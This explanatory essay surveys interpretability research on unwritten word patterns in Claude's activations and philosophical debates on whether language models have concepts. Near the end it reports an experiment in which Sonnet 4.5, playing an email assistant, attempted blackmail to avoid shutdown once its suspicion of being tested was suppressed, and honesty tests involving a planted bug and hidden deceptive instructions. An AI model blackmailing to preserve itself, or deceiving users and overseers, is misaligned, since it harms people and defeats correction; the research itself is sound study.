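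Swaps worked less often outside geography. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Swaps mostly failed where the original word pattern had been weak. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in patterns that don't correspond to the number tokens.

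### A partial replication

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three commentaries by outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond to the research. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

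Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives a rough picture of it. But the replication had mixed results. Swaps had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, while tests involving several languages and misspelled words worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

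The questions with an intermediate step seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The explanation may therefore be simpler: champagne makes the model represent something generally French, and "capital city" turns this into Paris, without the model identifying the country first. Nanda thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely for Claude, and suspects that the questions for Qwen were too easy. For now, the best evidence for unwritten intermediate steps comes from models whose activations outsiders can't examine.

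### Writing Spanish without "Spanish"

The researchers tested whether all of a model's information about a subject passes through these word patterns, which would make it natural to say that the model thinks in silent words. They used eight passages, including one in Spanish that never mentioned its language. "Spanish" appeared on the lists whatever the model's task was. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French".

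| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

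To continue in Spanish, the model must have some information about which language it is reading, evidently in a form that the swap didn't change. The word pattern matters when the model has to name the language or answer a new question about it.

In another experiment, Claude used a word pattern only when a question required one. Claude can continue a text while breaking each line at about the right width, which means keeping track of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared on the lists while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The model could also give the first letter of the number, and the swap changed that answer from F to S. The swap didn't change where the model broke its lines.

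The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for tokens the model was likely to write next, so that it could still write them. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging whether a text was positive or a sentence was grammatical.

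The model could also still pick the odd one out of a group after losing the strongest word patterns. That is a form of sorting things by kind, one of the usual marks of having a concept. The difference between what the model lost and what it kept looks partly like the difference between producing an answer and recognising one, but Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the patterns.

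Removing the patterns hurt the model's performance on a set of maths problems less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps replaced steps the model would otherwise have done internally. If so, a model needs a written chain of thought most when it can't hold an intermediate result in its activations.

### Keeping something in mind on request

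Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research, ran early experiments on whether a model can control these patterns. In one, he asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the list in many layers, and "lemon", "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. When he asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the list contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

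Without such instructions, the fruits and numbers almost never appeared, but much of the effect seems to come from simply mentioning them. The subject appeared nearly as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. Forbidding the model to think about the subject also made little difference. However, telling the model that the subject was irrelevant brought the rate well below that of a bare mention. This comparison is better evidence of control, since both prompts mentioned the subject.

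A concept active in a model this way may be little more than a label. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. The score for "python" rose sharply. They also used a probe that could tell real Python from JavaScript, after removing the contribution of word patterns from the probe. The instruction hardly changed the probe's reading, although real Python changed it a great deal. The model kept the word "Python" active but seems to have kept representing the code as JavaScript. The results were similar when the researchers asked the model to imagine that a noun was a verb or that a present-tense sentence was in the past.

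The model could keep two subjects active about as easily as one, but a subject and a sum interfered with each other. The answer to the sum appeared near the top of a list in 95% of trials when the sum was the only task, and in 72% when the model was also told to think about something else. Nanda reproduced the basic effect of such instructions on Qwen 3.6 27B, with what the commentary calls moderate success.

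The researchers also adapted a test from earlier work on introspection. They told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, and let the model complete the sentence by naming it. When they had planted the pattern for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model wrote "lightning" at that point and not earlier in the reply. Overall, it named the planted concept in most trials.

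When the researchers had planted nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The test therefore can't show that a model can detect whether someone has planted a thought, but it does show that a pattern at one position can stay available for a report many tokens later. Part of the mechanism is a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads best at carrying word patterns, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

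### When does a model choose its sport?

In the secret-number game, models claimed to have chosen a number and then behaved as if they hadn't. The results above probably differ because the prompt and the weights already make "soccer" a likely answer, which the model can recompute at every position without having to store it. A random number isn't settled until the model writes it.

It is less clear when the model settles on soccer. In the main experiment, the researchers read the list only at the colon just before the answer and made the swap at every position. The model could have decided when the user told it to think of a sport, or only when it had to name one.

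In a smaller test, the researchers gave a model seven prompts that asked it to think of something and not reveal it yet. The answer it later gave was already at or near the top of a list while the model was reading the user's message. Before the same model was trained as an assistant, the answer usually didn't appear until the reply.

Seven prompts is a very small sample, and an early leaning toward an answer is not yet a choice. A model's activations over a message are the same each time it is sent that message. So if the model writes "soccer" on some runs and "tennis" on others, those activations can only have set the odds of each answer. If it always writes "soccer", the early pattern may already determine the answer, but then the answer reflects a fixed preference rather than a random choice.

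Researchers could swap the pattern only while the model reads the message. If the model then named rugby, the early pattern would have influenced the later answer. The "lightning" result suggests this could happen, since the planted pattern was also in the user's message.

### Are the patterns words or concepts?

These findings make it hard to maintain that a model must write a word before it can use the concept the word stands for. A defender of the articulation claim could instead argue that models think in words they don't write. This is hard to refute with the lens, which finds patterns by their tendency to make the model write something and labels each with a single token. It would miss even an important concept if that concept had no such tendency.

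Some of the experiments suggest that a word pattern does more than make the model likely to say the word. In one, the model read "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower". It then had to name either the country described or a country the sentence did *not* describe. Removing the pattern for "France" from late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. When the pattern was removed from earlier layers instead, the model could still name France when asked for the country described, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. At those layers, the pattern helped the model avoid the word. Removing the pattern for another country had a much smaller effect.

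The patterns also don't always match the language the model is using. When someone asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" were on the lists next to the Chinese answer. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This may only mean that the model works internally in English, but the English word is at least not the one it is about to write.

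A concept also doesn't always correspond to one pattern. After the model read the word "shark", its list of unspoken words contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a list of 80 related words, its lists after the first few words contained nearly all 80, including words it had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the whole category with a collection of word patterns.

In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, point out that tokens match concepts poorly. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have a token, while "sheepdog" may not have one. A model might also distinguish a dog that acts from a dog that is acted on, a difference no token expresses.

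Nanda's team found a possible example of concepts that the English vocabulary misses. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including ones that mean "what does this mean?" The lens showed these tokens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Pushing the activations away from them made the model more likely to miss the pun and praise eggs as breakfast. The result is preliminary, because the team chose the examples by hand and just removing the patterns had little effect. But it suggests that a model can represent that a sentence needs interpreting, and that the lens finds this only if the vocabulary has a token for it.

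Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the patterns they found are word-like. A model can act only by producing tokens, so it may be efficient for its internal parts to exchange results in a form close to its vocabulary. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual equivalent. Alternatively, the researchers may have found only part of what the model uses. The Spanish experiment gives some support to this second explanation, because the model's information about the language survived outside the patterns the researchers changed.

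### Descriptions longer than a word

Two extensions of the lens show that its one-token limit comes partly from the method. For the first, the researchers took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that each word would naturally complete. They derived a pattern for each word from the activations just before the word was due to appear. On a question involving photosynthesis, the ordinary lens found only "phot", while the new one found the whole word. Swapping the new pattern for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

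The second extension uses additional trained models to describe activations in short phrases. Before Haiku 4.5 began replying to a user who said they had taken far too much of a painkiller, one of these phrases was "that's dangerous!" Phrases can also express how ideas fit together, whereas a list of single words could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing whether the model has connected them.

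Natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into sentences. A second model describes the activations in ordinary language, and a third tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. These two are trained together to make the reconstruction close to the original. As a result, the descriptions can include invented details that help with the reconstruction but don't describe what the first model represents. The method also takes much more compute than the lens.

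Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods by having an AI agent judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six conversations. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoders on four of the conversations and clearly worse on two. In one of those two, a user wrote in English about a sleepless night drinking vodka, and Opus replied in Russian. The autoencoders' output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing Russian at that point. The autoencoders may have detected something that no single token expresses, or their output may have been unfounded. The comparison can't show which, because the researchers took the right answers from an earlier study that used the autoencoders.

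Even an accurate description in sentences wouldn't show that a model thinks in sentences, because the method always produces sentences, just as a person describing a photograph has to use words.

### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons silently with things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted each of 10,000 tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model to give a thoughtful answer based on principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained it only on these answers, not on continuing the tasks.

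They then tested the model without interrupting it. In one set of tests, the model played an agent that had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and now had to report on its progress. In another, it had a professional role and hidden instructions to deceive the user. They scored both sets from 0 (most honest) to 1 (most dishonest).

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with patterns removed |
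|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

For the last column, the researchers removed word patterns such as "ethical" and "truth" that had become more active with training. In the first test, this undid nearly all of the improvement and did not affect the original model. In the second, it undid part of the improvement but also raised the original model's dishonesty score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the removal's effect on the trained model probably had nothing to do with the training.

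The researchers think this supports their view that models use the same representations to report and to reason silently. Nanda likes the experiment but thinks it provides little evidence about the lens in particular, because many theories would predict that practice at talking about honesty makes a model more honest. The removal test addresses part of this objection, at least for the planted bug. The model never wrote out any reflections in these tests, so the improvement can't depend on rereading them.

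In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It normally wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that a suspicion the model didn't write down had helped keep it from attempting blackmail. Nanda objects that removing the patterns may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and that their absence from its reasoning then changed what it did. Repeating the experiment with a model that has to act without writing any reasoning first could help separate these explanations.

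### Does this amount to a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the word patterns to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in the brain. According to this theory, many specialised systems work in parallel without our being aware of them. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited size, where all the systems can read it.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the research a landmark. But in the first draft of their commentary, they objected that it had not shown ignition. In people, a faint image tends either to reach awareness fully or to fade away. They proposed showing a model an image at different contrasts to see whether the word patterns would switch on suddenly at some threshold.

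Anthropic's researchers then ran a related test with ambiguous text, replacing the name of a country in a sentence with a mathematical blend of two countries. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, roughly where the lists of words began to make sense, they were usually close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had also thought that 25 active patterns were a lot, since people can usually keep only three or four things in mind. Further tests showed that only about six words from a list of unrelated words were present at any time, and one or two in any single layer. They accept that this indicates a limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits are like those in people.

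A forward pass also lacks the loops of signals that the brain uses to sustain a thought. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the tokens the model writes and then reads, may partly make up for this. They also note that Claude has no body and keeps no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self it has is likely to be very different from a person's.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of Claude's representations are available for both reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single stream, in which the current contents help determine what comes next. The word patterns have unusually wide effects on the rest of the network, but the lens selects patterns that influence what the model says, so one would expect wide effects even if the patterns had little else in common. Butlin and colleagues call the findings the most significant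 evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has produced, but they remain very uncertain whether models have experiences.

The articulation claim doesn't depend on how this debate turns out, because Claude could use "spider" as a step toward answering "8" without having a workspace or any experiences. That still leaves open whether Claude is using a concept of spiders or only a word linked to many others.

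## What having a concept would require

Whether Claude has a concept of spiders depends partly on what having a concept requires, and philosophers disagree about this. Some judge by the conclusions a thinker can draw, others by how freely the thinker combines ideas, or by the thinker's links to the world and to other speakers. Almost none of these accounts requires anyone to say or write a word each time they use a concept, so they do little to support the articulation claim. They matter more for the parroting question, because a model that has a concept on one account may be only parroting on another.

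### What follows from "that's red"

Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, so Brandom denies that it has the concept of red. He builds on Wilfrid Sellars, who thought that genuinely reporting what one sees takes both a reliable response and a grasp of what the report implies.

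Much of what Brandom means by inference depends on the meanings of words rather than on formal logic. For example, someone who learns that a creature is a spider can conclude that it isn't an insect, because of what "spider" and "insect" mean. Brandom calls this "material inference". A language model would meet his condition if it drew such conclusions in new cases, rejected ones that don't follow, and gave up a claim when it learned something incompatible with it. The experiment that swapped "France" for "China" inside Claude provides some evidence of this, because the answers changed as one would expect if they all followed from one premise.

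A text-only model seems to be the reverse of the parrot, since it can infer a great deal from "that's red" but has never seen anything red. Brandom calls his own view strong inferentialism. It holds that a concept's role includes its links to perception and action, such as the link between seeing a ripe tomato and saying "that's red". Hyper-inferentialism counts only inferences between sentences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) concludes that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, and that models that also take images could fit the strong version.

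Like a text-only model, people who have been blind since birth can't see red, but they can reason about colours, and it would be odd to say they have no concept of red. Brandom could explain this by saying that they belong to a community whose sighted members can correct them. A text-only model has learned from that community's writing, but that may not make it a member of it.

For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment, and speakers keep score of what each of them has committed to and is entitled to say. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models only supply possible moves in this game, while people decide what the moves count as. A defender of the models could reply that a chatbot can give reasons for a claim and withdraw it when a user points out a contradiction. This shows that the chatbot can keep score, but not that anyone can hold it to account. If it gives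 bad medical advice, people blame the company that runs it. This is a difference in social standing, but less clearly one in understanding. In Brandom's theory, understanding an assertion means tracking its consequences and the speaker's right to make it, and a model might do that without being able to make assertions of its own.

### Recombining thoughts

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different condition in 1982, the generality constraint. If someone can think that a is F and that b is G, they must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the spider is old and that the kettle is dirty can also think that the spider is dirty and that the kettle is old.

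Being able to recombine concepts makes a thinker's abilities grow quickly. With concepts of m things and n properties, a thinker can have m × n thoughts from only m + n concepts. Someone who can think about a spider, a kettle and a postman, and about being old, dirty and in the kitchen, can have nine thoughts. Learning one more property adds three more. A system that had stored "the spider is old" as a single unit would gain nothing from learning about dirty kettles.

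The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes weaker and stronger ways of meeting the constraint. An animal that can represent green fruit and blue bugs might represent blue fruit only when it sees one, and might be unable to do anything useful with that representation. A more capable thinker can form the new combination without seeing an example. For a language model, a prompt that contains the combination is much like seeing an example, so a better test is whether the model can form a new combination unprompted and reason from it.

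In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many small artificial languages to combine new words. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested the network on Lake and Baroni's grammar and on similar ones with slightly different rules, and found that it failed by Lake and Baroni's own standards. Some tests put a word such as "fep", which the network had seen only once and on its own, where it had seen other words. Small changes to the training data could make such a network blatantly unsystematic. These results are weak evidence about Claude, which is far larger and learned from real languages, but they show that good overall results can hide gaps in a system's ability to recombine what it has learned.

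One objection is that the constraint is too strict, because even human language doesn't combine so neatly. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) argues that the meaning of words shifts with context and that people often generalise by analogy. It also describes research in which models treated a cop arresting a thief as more likely than the reverse, but this often depended on the exact wording. A defender of Evans can reply that the constraint is about thoughts, and that irregular wording doesn't stop anyone from thinking that the thief arrested the cop. The reply seems right, but it makes the constraint harder to test, because a model that can represent this scene may still give the sentence a low probability if the event is unlikely.

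Another response is to treat systematicity as a matter of degree. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) uses Robert Hadley's distinction between weak and strong systematicity. A weakly systematic system can handle new sentences if it has seen each word in every position the grammar allows during training. A strongly systematic one can also handle a familiar word in a new position, including inside a subordinate clause.

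### Inferences that a thinker must find compelling

Christopher Peacocke thought that a theory of a concept should say what someone has to do to possess it, and that there is nothing more to the concept's nature. Fodor quotes his condition for "and" in the London Review of Books' *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book. Conjunction is the concept C for which a thinker finds certain inferences "primitively compelling", and does so because of their form. The inferences are:

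- from p and q, infer p C q
- from p C q, infer p
- from p C q, infer q

"Primitively" means roughly that the thinker doesn't accept the inferences because of some other belief. A model could meet the condition for "and" if it accepted these inferences whatever p and q were, including nonsense, and did so because of their form. It is harder to establish that the form is the reason. A model might continue "Paris is large and Lyon is old, so" with "Paris is large" only because the words are in the prompt. Researchers would have to find the activations that represent the form of the sentence and show that changing them changes the conclusion.

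Peacocke's conditions for having concepts such as "red" also involve experiences. A text-only model might therefore have the concept "and" but not "red".

*Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) objects that Peacocke's account is circular, because nobody can find the step to "p and q" compelling unless they can already think "p and q". Peacocke can answer that his condition for having a concept describes the role the concept plays without first assuming which concept it is, just as we can define a goalkeeper as the player who may handle the ball. The paper also objects that he has no good way to separate inferences that make up a concept from ones that rest on factual beliefs.

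The other problem, which is more serious for ordinary concepts, is that it isn't clear whether having eight legs is part of the concept of a spider or just a fact about spiders. Someone who thinks that spiders have six legs seems to have the concept but be wrong about spiders. Peacocke later relied on implicit conceptions, which guide people's use of a concept even if they can't state them, but according to *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke*, the same difficulty returns. Fodor went further and rejected the idea that having a concept means knowing how to use something. Peacocke's account works well for logical words, but there is no agreed list of inferences for "spider".

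### Conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to many other concepts. Their example is a postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use a scent. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could use one to buy a stamp. Similarly, people can use the equation force = mass × acceleration without being able to say what forces or masses ultimately are.

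If this is right, a model has part of the concept of a stamp once its internal states for "stamp", "letter" and "delivery" are related in the right way. We can't determine whether it does from its training data and its goal of predicting text. As evidence that models can learn such relations, Piantadosi and Hill mention that a text-only model given a few examples of real colours can match its other colour words to the right colours.

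They also compare language models to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one would be. Text might likewise reveal things that it doesn't contain, because people's concepts shaped it. The comparison makes it plausible that a model can infer a hidden structure, but it doesn't show that doing so amounts to having a concept, since few people would say that AlphaFold has a concept of zinc.

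Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that very different things can share the same structure. In logic, "A and B" is true only when both A and B are true. A type of electrical circuit follows the same pattern, with its output on only when both inputs are on, but the circuit doesn't mean "and". So even if a model follows the rules for "and" perfectly, its "and" joins statements only if the things it joins are statements.

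Piantadosi and Hill could reply that many things fit a single rule, but far fewer fit the thousands of relations between "stamp", "letter", "payment" and everything connected to them. This narrows the possibilities without proving that only one is left. They also don't claim that models have any concept in full. They treat reference, the relation between a word and the things it stands for, as one part of a concept's role, and say that reference matters more for some concepts than others.

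### Recognising the same thing again

The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that having a concept of something is largely being able to recognise it as the same thing across its different appearances. Someone might know a neighbour's cat by its face, by the sound of its bell and by the neighbour's remark that it has got out again. Because they recognise the same cat each time, they can apply what they learned about it before. Millikan counts hearing about a thing as another way of detecting it, and thinks that people can have some concepts entirely through language.

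To have the concept of a spider, a model would have to treat "spider", "the animal that spins webs" and the French "araignée" as the same animal. Claude's pattern for "spider" became active when Claude read a description of the animal, which is some evidence of this. For a stronger test, researchers could tell a model something new about an animal under one description and see whether it uses the information under another. A model would also have to distinguish different things with the same name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model could mix up the millions of people called Muhammad because it has only one vector for the name. The model does start with one vector, but attention then changes it to fit the context.

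Millikan's view suggests how a model could keep track of spiders through text, though a sceptic could say that it tracks only words, because "spider" and "the animal that spins webs" appear in similar texts. A birdwatcher who can't recognise a curlew's call can keep track of curlews through a friend who can, as long as what the friend says depends on the curlews. Much of what people write about spiders depends on spiders in this way. But the birdwatcher can ask the friend again, while a model's training text is fixed, so a model that only continues text keeps track of the world less well than one that gets new reports from its users.

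### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that text alone isn't enough is a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Williams (2025) retells it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It doesn't know English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place.

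In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of the two people sending messages over it. Its answers may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut, and what it knows about the signal for "coconut" wouldn't help it pick one out from several objects. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean.

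Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus couldn't find the coconut, but they think Bender and Koller assume, without arguing for it, that meaning depends on reference. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", don't refer to an object, and people had a concept of water long before anyone could identify it by its chemical composition. The octopus likewise lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like. This reply seems right but incomplete. People who knew no chemistry could still find water, so they had a kind of contact with it that the octopus doesn't have with coconuts.

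Another reply is that the octopus could work out something like a map of the islanders' world from the pattern of their signals. Williams warns that a match in structure isn't enough, because almost any two structures match in some way. The system also has to use the match, and the match has to explain why the system succeeds. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these links to find the shortest way to a goal.

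This is harder to show for a language model. Its internal arrangement of colour words may resemble the arrangement of the colours, but only because people write similar things about similar colours. The model might then succeed by tracking the text rather than the colours. Williams thinks text-only models could still represent the world, depending on what explains their success.

### Does a chatbot have a different job?

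Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots could share people's concepts but pure language models could not, because they have different functions. A pure language model's function is to continue text, so it needs to represent only facts about text. It may correctly answer that Richard I was king of England before John, but perhaps only because people often write that he was. A medical chatbot's function is to work out what is wrong with its users, so it needs to represent their rashes and headaches.

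Butlin thinks a chatbot can share the concept of a headache without ever having had one, by deferring to people who know more. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who believes they have arthritis in the thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, but the belief is still about arthritis because the patient means by the word what doctors mean and would accept a correction. In Butlin's example, a chatbot calls a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo" and changes its use of the word when a user corrects it.

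Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to Butlin's view. Suppose a company trains a language model to be a chatbot, but the model is already so good at conversation that the training changes none of its weights. Butlin would have to say that the chatbot understands language and the original model does not, although they are identical. If people then copied both, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, which Søgaard finds absurd.

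Otherwise identical things can differ because of their history. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, is not money. But it is strange to say that Søgaard's two models differ in understanding because of their history, since the difference would never affect anything they do.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière also look at functions. Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that they think an internal state can be about something only if it has a causal link to that thing and belongs to a system with a function that concerns the world. Text provides the link, just as books link people today to Aristotle. Learning to predict text doesn't seem to provide the function, but they suggest that later training might, for instance when people rate a model's answers for truth. A prompt with worked examples might also provide it, because the examples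 set a standard for getting the task right. Learning the rules of a game such as tic-tac-toe from records of play might too.

Grindrod is sceptical that later training makes the difference, because it adds little to what models can do. That was a reasonable description in early 2024, but companies have since trained models much more heavily on tasks such as programming, where the answer has to work. The size of the contribution also seems the wrong thing to measure, since a small step can be essential, as sharpening is to making a knife. Grindrod mentions that Butlin has since changed his view.

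In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that training is a selective process of the kind that can give a model's internal states a function. Someone could object, along the lines of Butlin's earlier argument, that training selects only for predicting text. But evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, and a heart still has the function of pumping blood, because that is how it helps an animal survive. In the same way, a state inside a model could have the function of tracking spiders if tracking them is how it helps the model predict text. So whether even a pure language model has such states depends on how it makes its predictions.

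### One set of statistics for two worlds

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that no amount of text could tell a model what words refer to. Let K be the concepts of one community and K′ those of another, in a world so different that the two communities have no concepts in common. Suppose that both have the same number of concepts and use the same words for them. Suppose also that

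P(w | c) ≈ P′(w | c)

for every word w and every preceding text c, where P and P′ are the probabilities of the next word in each community. A model that has learned these probabilities can't tell whether "spider" stands for a concept in K or an entirely different one in K′. Nissani concludes that the model doesn't know what any of its words mean.

The doubtful step is the claim that two such communities could exist. Nissani argues that whatever exists is possible, so if one community's language has these probabilities, another's could too. This doesn't follow, just as the existence of a person's fingerprints doesn't mean that a fish could have them. A second set of concepts would be easy to find for a language with three words, but in English it would have to fit everything people write about spiders, legs and the number eight at once. Nissani also leaves out synonyms and words with several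 meanings for simplicity, and would be surprised if such details made the difference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar idea with a weaker assumption. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English in which the words mean wildly different things, and argue that if all the statistics stayed the same, a model would learn the same weights. If they are right, a model's weights don't determine what its words refer to, but many philosophers think the same is true of a person's brain. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different substance. Someone there could have the same thoughts running through their head as someone on Earth and still be referring to a different substance, because of what is around them. A language model's words might get their reference from the community that wrote the text.

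### Reference from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend this answer. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye tell it, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, so she must be referring to him although she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to him because of the name's history in her community. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer too, because its training text consists of words with histories like this.

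Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this view, added that the speaker must intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did, so someone who calls their pet aardvark Napoleon isn't referring to the emperor. Grindrod tries to avoid requiring this intention by adapting Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished "producers", who know the person and can add new information about them, from "consumers", who only draw on what others have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks that language models are consumers of every name they use, so they can refer but depend on people to keep words connected to the world. But Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice of using a name.

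Søgaard objects that if a word's history were enough for reference, too many systems could refer. A model might learn from its training only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. Its words would have the same history as Claude's, but nobody would say it understands them. Grindrod can reply that a consumer must also have absorbed the information that goes with a name. That seems right, but it makes reference depend on what is inside the model as well as on the community.

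Søgaard reaches much the same view by comparing five positions in the debate and rejecting all of them in favour of a sixth.

| Position | Do models grasp relations between words? | Do their words refer to things? | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because their internal structure resembles the world's | Søgaard's earlier work |
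| Community | Yes | Yes, because of the history of the words | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only if they have learned from people's feedback | Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Combined | Yes | Yes, because of both internal structure and history | Søgaard |

The combined position, that both internal structure and a word's history matter, is plausible because words differ in how much they depend on each. Colours have a rich structure that a model can reproduce, so having the concept "red" may depend mostly on internal structure. A name such as "Peano" has little structure of its own, so its history matters more.

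Søgaard's evidence for the internal part is that programs can match the word vectors of two languages, such as English and German, without a dictionary and produce correct translations. This shows that the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly, but it doesn't connect either language to the world. Søgaard partly accepts this. He calls a match with some other representation "weak" reference, as opposed to "strong" reference to the things themselves, so the sixth position is less bold than it sounds.

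### Meaning what one says

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that everything language models write is literally meaningless, because words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Most people would still say that her statement is false, because she meant the animal.

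They think this applies to every word. The same sounds or marks could belong to endless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which language's conventions apply. They allow that the intention can be implicit, and that a child can have one without knowing what a convention is. But they deny that models have even implicit intentions, because a model's vector for "bat" is the same whatever the word means, training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and the software chooses tokens partly at random.

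The claim about "bat" is wrong about current models, for the same reason as the claim about "Muhammad". The other reasons describe how people build and run a model, and they don't rule out that it has developed something like an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an implicit intention consists in a thought's role in explaining what someone says. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" suggests that something inside Claude explains its answer about the number of legs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this internal state isn't a thought about spiders, but then they would need an argument, separate from the one about intentions, that models lack concepts.

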